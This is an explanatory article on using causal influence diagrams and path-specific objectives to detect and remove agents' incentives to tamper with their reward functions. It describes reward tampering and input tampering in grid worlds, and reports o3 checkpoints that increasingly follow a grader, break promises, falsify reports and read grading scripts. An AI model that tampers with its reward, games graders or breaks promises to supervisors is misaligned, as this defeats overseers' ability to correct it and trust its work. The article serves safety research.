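# Causal incentive analysis and path-specific objectives for reward tampering

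## Background: reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

Reward tampering happens when an artificial agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever computes the reward, instead of by doing the task its designers intended. Causal incentive analysis uses a diagram of causes and effects to determine in advance whether an agent could gain from such interference. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for this. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the test to design training objectives that ignore whatever an agent achieves through protected parts of the world. Both papers assume familiarity with some ideas from reinforcement learning and causal theory.

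### Reward and the process behind it

At each time step, a reinforcement learning agent takes an action, its environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns that state a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase the expected sum of rewards. The designers therefore need both an agent that is good at getting reward and a source of reward that gives it for the right things.

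*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls that source the reward process. It includes everything between what happens in the world and the number that reaches the agent: the reward function itself (usually a program on a nearby computer), the sensors that feed it, and often a channel through which a user can correct it. The channel matters because good reward functions are hard to write from scratch, so designers often train them from human feedback.

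The observed reward is the number the reward process outputs, and the intended reward is the number that would encourage the task the designers want done. The implemented reward function is the one that runs, and the intended reward function is the one the designers would like to run. Let $R(S;\Theta)$ be a reward function whose behaviour depends on parameters $\Theta$. At time $t$, in state $S_t$, the agent observes $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, while the intended reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. The implemented parameters carry a time index because a user's correction or the agent can change them.

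### Tampering and gaming

The running example in the reward tampering paper is a small grid world where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, so the intended reward function gives +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock.

In one version of the grid, each of the two weights has its own tile, and stepping on the tile flips that weight between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both weights to their intended values. The implemented reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake, so the agent should visit the user tile to have the weights corrected. An agent that maximizes observed reward will instead set both weights to +1 and bring both diamonds and rocks to the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0. If it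 had done the intended task and put only the diamond in the goal area, it would have observed a reward of 1.

Designers assume, often implicitly, that certain conditions will hold under which the implemented reward function matches the intended one, or comes to match it. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not steer around the user and does not step on the weight tiles. Reward function tampering occurs when an agent influences the reward function by making such a condition fail, for example by rewriting the source code or corrupting the feedback that trains the function.

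Input tampering falsifies the information the reward function receives but leaves the function itself unchanged. In another version of the grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of four tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare this to taping a picture onto a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

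Input tampering is a change, beyond the range the designers intended, in the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the reward function's input. Under this definition, an agent that changes its view by turning its head is not tampering, but holding a picture in front of a camera can count as tampering even though the camera still works as before. When the agent and the reward function share sensors, the agent has some reason not to tamper, because it may need accurate observations to find its way. It no longer has this reason if the two use separate sensors.

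Both kinds of tampering differ from gaming a badly written reward function. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes an agent that learned to raise its score in the racing game Coast Runners by repeatedly collecting power-ups instead of finishing the course. On the usual account, the scoring rule was unchanged and its inputs were accurate, but the rule rewarded the wrong behaviour. A better rule would have fixed that problem, but it would not help against an agent that can replace the rule, because a reward function cannot penalise anything once it has been replaced.

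The literature uses these terms somewhat inconsistently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering at the start of their paper but later describe input tampering as a special kind of gaming. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use "reward hacking" for any case where a system optimises a misspecified objective without doing the intended task, which includes the boat. The important distinction for the causal method is whether the agent has changed the reward function or the link between the world and the function's inputs; if it has changed neither, it is gaming.

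The modeller also has to decide what counts as the reward function. In the grid, a weight tile is like any other tile until the modeller labels it, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accept that no one can identify reward function tampering from a standard model of states, actions and rewards alone. This makes automatic detection difficult, but it is less of a problem for an analysis done at the design stage, because the designers know which program they meant to use as the reward function.

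### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a graph of variables joined by arrows, with no loops, in which some of the variables belong to an agent. The agent chooses the values of the decision nodes, drawn as squares, to maximize the expected sum of the utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds. All other variables are chance nodes (some papers call them "structure nodes"), drawn as circles.

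An arrow into a chance or utility node represents direct causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, usually dotted, that shows what the agent knows when it chooses. A policy may depend only on those variables and any randomness of its own. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to keep a user fit. The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an information link from step count to recommendation but none from physical activity.

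The strongest assumptions in a causal influence diagram are generally expressed by its missing arrows. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ allows $Y$ to depend on $X$ but does not require it to. If no directed path leads from $X$ to $Y$, however, $X$ cannot affect $Y$. The omitted arrows are therefore the first place to look when disputing a conclusion drawn from the diagram.

The standard example in *Agent Incentives* is a content recommender. An algorithm chooses posts $D$ to show a user, the posts influence the user's opinion $O$, and the utility $U$ is the user's clicks. Arrows run from $D$ to $O$, from $O$ to $U$, and directly from $D$ to $U$, since people click on some posts more than others whatever their opinions. The designers want the algorithm to choose posts that suit the user's interests, without raising clicks by showing polarising material that makes the user's clicking more predictable.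 A fuller version of the diagram adds the user's original opinions and a model of those opinions, which the algorithm consults before choosing posts. The same diagram represents reward tampering if the implemented reward function replaces the opinion and the reward replaces the clicks.

### Structural models, interventions and nested counterfactuals

A causal influence diagram shows which variables can affect which, and a structural causal influence model also specifies how. The model is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P\rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram and $\mathcal{E}$ contains one background variable for each node, representing all of that node's unmodelled causes. The set $\mathbf{F}$ contains a function for each non-decision node that determines its value from its parents in the graph and its own background variable. Finally, $P$ is a probability distribution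 over the background variables, which must be independent of one another, so any shared cause of two nodes must appear in the diagram as a node.

All the randomness in such a model comes from the background variables, so their values $\varepsilon$ and a policy $\pi$ together determine every other variable. The model doesn't specify a function for the decision because the agent chooses that function, which is called a policy. Once a policy is added, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, and Pearl's tools apply to it.

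The simplest of those tools is the intervention $do(X=x)$, which replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. This cuts every arrow into $X$, so the change can affect only variables downstream of $X$. The value of another variable $Y$ under the intervention is written $Y_x$.

Carey illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, and healthy grass usually goes with a running sprinkler. Someone who sees healthy grass should therefore put the chance that the sprinkler is on at 90%, but someone who lays healthy turf should leave it at 50%, because laying turf has no effect on the sprinkler.

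Incentive analysis needs one step more. In the recommender, posts affect clicks along two routes, and the question is how much of the effect goes by way of the user's opinion. An intervention on the posts changes both routes together. The nested counterfactual $U_{O_d}$ separates them:

$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) := U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

We compute it for one user, represented by one setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables. First, we find the opinion $o$ this user would have if the algorithm showed the posts $d$. Then we set the opinion to $o$ by intervention, keep the posts that the policy actually selects, and count the user's clicks on those posts.

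Suppose half of all users are impressionable and political posts stir them up. The other half always stay calm, and apolitical posts leave everyone calm. Apolitical posts get 3 clicks from any user, while political posts get 6 from a stirred-up user and 2 from a calm one. The policy is to show political posts, and $d$ stands for showing apolitical ones.

| Quantity | Impressionable user | Steady user | Average |
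|---|---|---|---|
| $U$: political posts, opinion as it turns out | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| $U_d$: apolitical posts, opinion as it turns out | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $U_{O_d}$: political posts, opinion as after apolitical posts | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The policy is the best available, since 4 is more than 3. But that comparison mixes the posts' own appeal with their effect on opinion. The last row holds the posts fixed and changes only the opinion, and the average drops from 4 to 2, so half the clicks depend on having stirred people up. For calm users, the political posts are the worse choice. The formal definition of an incentive to control a variable rests on the comparison with the posts held fixed, between $U_{O_d}$ and $U$.

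*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a more everyday example. A lecturer's decision to put a lecture online affects test scores directly and through attendance. The nested counterfactual is the test score if the lecture were not online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

Quantities like these combine what happens under one choice with what would have happened under another, and no experiment observes the same user in both situations. Carey reports the criticism that they therefore cannot be estimated without assumptions that are untestable even in principle, though in many cases they can be bounded. Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out that in a designed system many of the causal relationships follow from the design itself. That seems a fair reply for the structure of a reward program, which the designers wrote,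 but it is a much weaker one for the effect of posts on somebody's opinions.

### Where the method comes from

Researchers in decision analysis developed influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make better decisions. The interventions and counterfactuals come from Pearl's causal models, and Philip Dawid proposed a hybrid of these models and influence diagrams in 2002. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues applied the diagrams to artificial agents in a 2019 preprint, but their measure of incentives counted events an agent cannot bring about. Under that measure, a chess program always had an incentive for its opponent to resign at once. Carey, Langlois and colleagues corrected this in 2020 by introducing structural causal influence models and considering only what the decision can influence. *Agent Incentives*, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues published at the AAAI conference on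 artificial intelligence in 2021, combines material from the two preprints. The reward tampering paper appeared in the journal *Synthese* the same year, and Farquhar and colleagues published path-specific objectives at AAAI in 2022.

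## Finding an incentive to control the reward process

To find out whether an agent could gain by tampering, an analyst first draws a diagram that shows the reward function as a separate variable. The analyst then reduces the problem to one decision and looks for a directed path from that decision through the reward function to the reward. Finding the path is easy, but the result depends mostly on how well the diagram matches the system.

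### Drawing the reward function as a node

In a standard model of reinforcement learning, arrows run from action to state and from state to reward. Doing the task and rewriting the reward program both change the state, so they follow the same path. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues separate them by giving the parameters of the reward function their own nodes. At each time step the diagram contains a state $S_t$, the implemented parameters $\Theta_t$ and a reward $R_t$ that depends on both. The parameters change according to a distribution

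$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The next parameters depend on the current ones because a program usually stays as it is. They also depend on the intended parameters $\Theta_*$ because the user makes corrections, and on the state and action because the agent may alter the program or avoid the user.

Representing input tampering requires another node in the diagram. Let $\Theta^O_t$ describe how the task-relevant features of the world relate to what the reward function receives, so that its input is $O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^O_t)$. A path through $\Theta^O_t$ is cause for concern, but a path through $O_t$ is not by itself, because doing the task and faking the input both affect the reward through $O_t$.

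In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the paths from the agent's first action correspond to different behaviours:

| Path | Example in the grid world |
|---|---|
| $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ | Pushing a diamond into the goal area |
| $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ | Stepping on a tile that flips a reward weight |
| $A_1 \to S_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$ | Walking up to such a tile in order to flip the weight on the next step |
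| $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Adding a fake diamond to the view |

A path through $\Theta$ also covers legitimate influence. An agent that visits the user and has its weights corrected affects its reward along $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, and so does an agent that flips a weight. The diagram can show that the agent may have a reason to influence the reward function, but the designers still have to specify which kinds of influence are improper.

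### Reducing many decisions to one

The formal test applies only to diagrams with a single decision, but most agents act many times. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, describes two ways to apply the test to such agents. An analyst can fix the policy for every decision except one. The later actions then become ordinary chance nodes, and the information links into them become causal arrows, so a path such as $A_1 \to S_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$ counts. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision that settles every action in advance.

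Choosing the whole policy at once works only when there is a single agent, and it hides which action an incentive belongs to. Fixing the later policy keeps that information but ignores how real policies adapt. An agent that has just made rocks valuable will normally go on to collect rocks, and a fixed later policy that collects only diamonds leaves out the reward from doing so. For reward function tampering, this simplification has little effect on whether the analysis finds an incentive, because the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ contains no later action.

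### The definition and the theorem

In Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues say that an instrumental control incentive exists on a variable $X$, in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$, if for all optimal policies $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D].$$

The decision context is what the agent observes before it chooses, and $U$ is its total utility. The right side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left side is the utility it expects from acting the same way when $X$ takes the value it would have had under the decision $d$. If the two sides differ, some of the effect of the agent's choice on its utility passes through $X$.

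The definition does not say which $d$ to use. The earlier version by Carey, Langlois and colleagues is more explicit. It requires that for every optimal policy, there is some context with positive probability and some alternative decision $d$ for which the two sides differ. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same idea by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through $X$ can affect utility.

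By Theorem 18, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one structural causal influence model with this diagram has the incentive.

An incentive to control $X$ requires a path from $D$ through $X$ to utility. If no such path exists, then either $D$ has no path to $X$ or $X$ has no path to utility. If $D$ cannot affect $X$, then $X_d = X$, so setting $X$ to $X_d$ changes nothing. If $X$ cannot affect utility, then utility stays the same whatever value $X$ takes. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$ for every setting of the background variables, so the expectations are equal and there is no incentive.

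For the other direction, suppose that a path $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$ exists. We can then build a model that has the incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later node on the path copy the one before it, and hold every variable off the path at 0. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and receives a utility of 1. If we set $X$ to the value it would have had under the decision 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and utility falls to 0, so the two sides of the definition differ.

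The variable may also lie at the end of the path, so the reward itself passes the test whenever the decision can reach it. If $X$ is the reward, $U_{X_d}$ is the reward under $d$, and the definition requires only that some other decision would give a different reward on average, which is true of any agent whose choices matter. The useful questions are therefore whether the agent has an incentive to control $\Theta$ or whatever supplies the reward function's input.

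### A worked example

Suppose that an agent makes one decision, which affects both the amount of useful output $S$ and a reward parameter $\Theta$. Its reward is $R = \Theta \times S$. The agent has three options, and nothing is random:

| Decision | $S$ | $\Theta$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Tamper | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Idle | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tampering takes time away from the task, so output falls from 10 to 4, but it is still optimal because the reward doubles. To test for an incentive on $\Theta$, we keep the decision at Tamper, which leaves $S$ at 4, and set $\Theta$ to the value it would have had under Work. The reward is then $1 \times 4 = 4$ instead of 20, so the incentive is present.

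Output also passes the test. If we keep $\Theta$ at 5 and set $S$ to its value under Work, the reward is 50. The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so it includes variables through which the optimal decision loses utility as well as those through which it gains.

An instrumental control incentive on $\Theta$ can exist even when the optimal policy leaves $\Theta$ alone, so finding one does not mean that an optimal agent will tamper. Suppose tampering took more time and left an output of only 1, for a reward of 5. Work would now be optimal, with a reward of 10. But if we keep the decision at Work and set $\Theta$ to its value under Tamper, the reward is $5 \times 10 = 50$, so the incentive remains. Detecting the incentive even in this case is arguably an advantage for a safety check, since the agent would start tampering if it found a quicker way to do it.

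### Value of control

An older concept, value of control, leaves out the question of whether the agent can reach the variable. A variable $X$ has positive value of control if the agent could expect more utility by choosing both its policy and the function $g^X$ that determines $X$:

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

A diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if $X$ still has a directed path to utility after we remove the information links that an optimal policy can ignore. The decision does not need a path to $X$. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, a man decides each morning whether to water his lawn. The weather affects the grass, so controlling the weather would be valuable to him. But watering the lawn does not affect the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it.

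In the diagram of a modifiable reward function, the current parameters $\Theta_1$ and the intended parameters $\Theta_*$ can both affect later rewards, so an agent might gain if it could set them. But it cannot influence either, because $\Theta_1$ is already fixed when the agent first acts and no arrow leads from an action to $\Theta_*$. Omitting that arrow is a substantial assumption if the agent spends its time talking to the people whose intentions $\Theta_*$ represents.

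Value of control can also be zero when much of the reward comes from tampering. In the original worked example, setting $\Theta$ to 5 while working would give a reward of 50 instead of 20. If tampering did not reduce output, the agent could earn 50 without any extra powers. Assuming that 5 is the highest possible value of $\Theta$, control over it would then add nothing, although 40 of the 50 units of reward would depend on the agent having changed it. There would still be an instrumental control incentive, because setting $\Theta$ back to 1 would reduce the reward to 10.

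### Limits of the path test

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. The path through $\Theta$ still exists, but the agent gains nothing by using it. They conclude that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists.

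A conclusion that no incentive exists holds only if the diagram is right and the other parts of the system stay as they are. A missing arrow can make a dangerous design look safe. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, one component (the actor) chooses actions to get high scores from another (the critic), which learns to predict reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the action, and no path leads from the action through the state of the world to that score. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the rewards that follow. Everitt, Fox and colleagues use this example to show that the single-decision test can miss an incentive when several components adapt to one another.

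The test also doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. Raising $\Theta$ from 1 to 1.001 creates the same path as raising it from 1 to 5. The worked example does measure how much reward depends on the change, but it uses the model's functions, which designers of a real system may know only roughly.

Finally, the definition is about optimal policies, so an agent can have an incentive to tamper and still not do it. A weak agent may never discover that tampering increases its reward, and a capable one may have learned to pursue something other than reward.

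### Why an agent chose its policy

In the second version of the worked example, the agent does honest work despite an incentive on $\Theta$, so a concept closer to the agent's actual reasons would be useful. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention for this purpose in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Their example is a man who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and also destroys a neighbour's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

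Put formally, an agent that follows policy $\pi$ intends the values of a set of variables $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}],$$

and no smaller set would do. The right-hand side is the utility of the alternative if $Y$ had the values that $\pi$ gives it. The full definition also lets an agent intend an outcome in some random circumstances and not in others.

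In the original example, the agent chooses Tamper. If $\Theta$ were guaranteed to be 5, working would give a reward of 50, which is more than 20, so the agent intends to change $\Theta$. In the version where tampering leaves an output of 1, the agent chooses Work for a reward of 10. If $\Theta$ were guaranteed to stay at 1, tampering would give a reward of only 1, so the agent is not working in order to preserve $\Theta$. If the output were guaranteed to be 10, idling would be as good as working. The agent therefore intends its output but has no intention regarding $\Theta$, even though it has an instrumental control incentive on $\Theta$.

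Ward and colleagues prove that intending an outcome and having an incentive to control it have the same graphical criterion. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and for every such path, there is a model in which the agent does intend it. So the diagram alone cannot distinguish an agent that tampers deliberately from one that could benefit from tampering but does not tamper.

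An agent's behaviour can provide some evidence of what it intends. If the agent changes its behaviour once an observer guarantees an outcome, this suggests that it intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course.

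The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew attention to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The behavioural test matches the formal definition only for agents that respond optimally to every change in their environment, which language models do at best approximately.

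### Evidence from trained models

A diagram with the reward as its utility node assumes that the agent pursues reward. A trained model might instead have learned to do what its developers intended. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs, rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells them apart by changing what a model believes the grader rewards.

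The researchers trained each model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and other documents that described fictional preferences. One copy of a model learned, for example, that the grader favours list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) while users favour explicit loops. Another copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, calls the difference between the two copies' behaviour the grader gap. The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because, in preliminary tests with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others shared its preferences. Following the grader could then have been a way of serving the user.

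The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered three coding style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law that served as a control. Covering each style choice with six pairs of parties and two directions for each preference required 36 finetuned models per checkpoint. The researchers evaluated these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

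On average, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and mixed on two other sets of tasks, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

They then replaced coding style with a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it.

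| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The difference between the conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

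Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise fits Redwood's view that Kimi K2.5 had learned the behaviour less thoroughly.

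The researchers found two explanations inadequate to account for the trend: that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and that they reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. However, the researchers could not rule out every difference between the sets of documents.

A model that changes its coding style to please a grader does not alter the grader, so none of this is direct evidence of reward tampering. Some behaviour came closer to tampering. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of samples. The experiments are mainly evidence about whether reward is the right utility node for a trained model. Reward seems a reasonable approximation for the late o3 checkpoint on coding tasks, and a better one than for the early checkpoint. If further training has the same effect on other models, designers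 cannot rely on a model being indifferent to reward, and have more reason to remove the path through $\Theta$ from its objective.

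## Rewriting the objective to remove the incentive

The incentive test checks for a path from the agent's decision through the reward function to the reward. Designers can try to block this path physically, for example by encrypting the reward program, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold as agents become more capable. Designers can instead leave the path in place and change what the agent maximizes, so that effects along the path no longer count toward the objective.

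### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for a part of the environment that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political opinions qualify because there may be no defensible way to rank them for a reward. An asset's price can qualify because the law may forbid deliberate attempts to influence it.

The reward function is delicate because designers cannot enforce a penalty for changing it. Suppose the designers in the worked example add a penalty of 15 for tampering. This lowers the reward for tampering from 20 to 5, so working, at 10, becomes the better choice. But the penalty is part of the reward function, so an agent that can rewrite the function can also delete the penalty and collect the full 20.

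Leaving the delicate state out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to influence it either. The recommender is rewarded only for clicks, but it can still increase its reward by changing users' opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state at each time step into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$, and look for an objective that gives the agent no reason to control $Z_t$. For reward tampering, $Z_t$ is the implemented parameters $\Theta_t$. A user can still correct these parameters, because the method does not aim to keep them constant. The method relies on stability, meaning that behaviour not aimed at the delicate state is unlikely to harm it.

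### Path-specific effects

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen causal paths. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* gives the example of a birth control pill that affects the risk of thrombosis in two ways. The pill produces a chemical in the blood that raises the risk, but it also prevents pregnancy, which would also raise the risk. To isolate the chemical's effect, we compare taking the pill with not taking it while holding pregnancy at whatever it would have been without the pill.

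*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. The natural direct effect holds the other variable at the level it would have taken without the treatment, while a controlled direct effect holds it at a level the analyst picks. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because the patient would take no aspirin without it. It does have a controlled direct effect if we give the patient aspirin in both cases.

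Pearl's general definition starts from a causal graph and a subgraph $g$ that contains the arrows whose influence should count. It compares a value $x$ of the cause with a reference value $\bar{x}$. Each variable $V_i$ has a function $f_i$ that takes its parents as inputs, and we replace it with

$$\bar f_i(\mathbf{pa}_i(g), \varepsilon_i) = f_i(\mathbf{pa}_i(g),\, \overline{\mathbf{pa}}_i,\, \varepsilon_i).$$

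Here $\mathbf{pa}_i(g)$ are the values of the parents whose arrows into $V_i$ belong to $g$. The remaining parents take the values $\overline{\mathbf{pa}}_i$ that they would have had under $\bar{x}$. The path-specific effect of $x$ is the difference between the outcomes under $x$ and $\bar{x}$ in this modified model.

In the worked example, working is the reference action, and the path-specific effect excludes the arrow from the decision to $\Theta$. The parameter then stays at 1 whatever the agent does. Tampering yields 4 and working yields 10, so the path-specific effect of tampering is −6. Its total effect, which includes the change in $\Theta$, is 20 − 10 = 10.

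### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn this effect into something an agent can maximize. To score an action $a$ at time $t$, a designer chooses a subgraph $G'$, a default action $\bar{a}$ and a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions. The policy is the one the agent currently expects to follow, and fixing it leaves only one decision to analyse. Definition 5.1 gives the path-specific objective as

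$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U},\varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}},$$

where $SE_{G'}$ is the path-specific effect on total utility $\mathcal{U}$, and $\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}$ is the model with the later policy and the default action filled in.

Proposition 1 applies this to delicate state. Let $G'$ be the diagram without the arrows that run from current and later actions and robust states into later delicate states. Then $G'$ admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state $\mathbf{Z}$, and the objective is equal to

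$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},a}(\varepsilon)$$

up to an additive constant. To calculate it, we first find the values the delicate state would take after the default action. We then work out the consequences of $a$ with those values imposed, and add up the reward. The constant is the expected utility of the default action. It is the same for every candidate action, so it does not affect which one scores best.

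With working as the default, $\Theta$ stays at 1:

| Decision | Output $S$ | Ordinary reward | Score with $\Theta$ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tamper | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Working now has the highest score. The incentive on $\Theta$ is also gone, because $\Theta$ has the same value under every decision in the modified model.

The first half of the proof follows from Theorem 18, since $G'$ has no directed path from the action to the delicate state. $G'$ leaves out the arrows from actions to $\Theta$ and also those from robust states to $\Theta$, because the agent could otherwise reach $\Theta$ through the robust state. For the second half, replacing the delicate state with $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ in every function that takes it as an input gives the formula above.

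The objective has the same form as $U_{X_d}$, the nested counterfactual in the incentive test, but here it is the quantity the agent maximizes.

The path through $\Theta$ still exists in the world, and the implemented reward function would output 20 after tampering. Training therefore has to use the calculated score of 4 instead.

### Choosing a baseline

Proposition 1 holds for any default action, but a bad default can produce a bad objective. If tampering were the default in the worked example, $\Theta$ would stay at 5 and the scores would be 50, 20 and 0. Working would still score highest, because $\Theta$ only rescales the reward. In the grid world, however, a default that set both weights to +1 would give the agent a reason to collect rocks, though no reason to touch the weight tiles.

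The baseline is the rule that supplies the values of the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three:

| Baseline | Values imposed on the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Those that would follow from a trusted policy | A simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | Those given by a rule for how the delicate state usually changes | Knowledge of its natural course |
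| Fixed state | Its current or initial value | A record of that value, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and regard the other two as heuristics. The policy baseline corresponds to Pearl's natural effects, because the delicate state takes the value it would have had in a specific alternative situation. The fixed-state baseline is closer to a controlled effect. It is better suited to a reward program that rarely changes than to a user's opinions, which may shift a good deal without the agent's influence.

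None of these values must depend on the action being scored, even indirectly. If the designers estimated $\Theta$ by reading the reward program after the agent had acted, they would find 1 after working and 5 after tampering, and the scores would return to 10 and 20. Using the delicate state's actual response to the action gives the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. The baseline also should not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that learning converges assume a fixed objective.

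### Current-reward-function optimization

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier designs amount to choosing one of these baselines. Current-reward-function optimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code, uses a fixed state. At time $k$, the agent predicts future states and scores them all with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

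A standard agent would use $\Theta_t$ in place of $\Theta_k$. Farquhar and colleagues also include in this group a proposal by Everitt, Carey and colleagues to train a recommender on a frozen model of the user's preferences.

An agent of this kind changes its objective whenever its reward function changes, so it may bring rocks to the goal area and later have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two ways to plan despite this inconsistency. They lead to opposite results in the grid world where the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user tile in that world is next to the agent's starting point and on the shortest route to the rocks.

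One kind of agent accounts for later changes to its reward function when it plans. It predicts that if it visits the user, it will then collect diamonds, which its current function scores at −1 each. If it avoids the user, it will collect rocks at +1 each. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the weight tiles alone and collects rocks. On the relevant path, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, a change in the reward function affects reward by changing the agent's next action.

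The other kind of agent ignores later changes to its reward function and plans as if the current one would govern all its future actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user tile, and it takes the shortest route, which crosses that tile. The user corrects the weights on the way, and the agent collects diamonds from then on. But it has no incentive to seek the correction, so it would have kept collecting rocks if the user tile had been out of its way.

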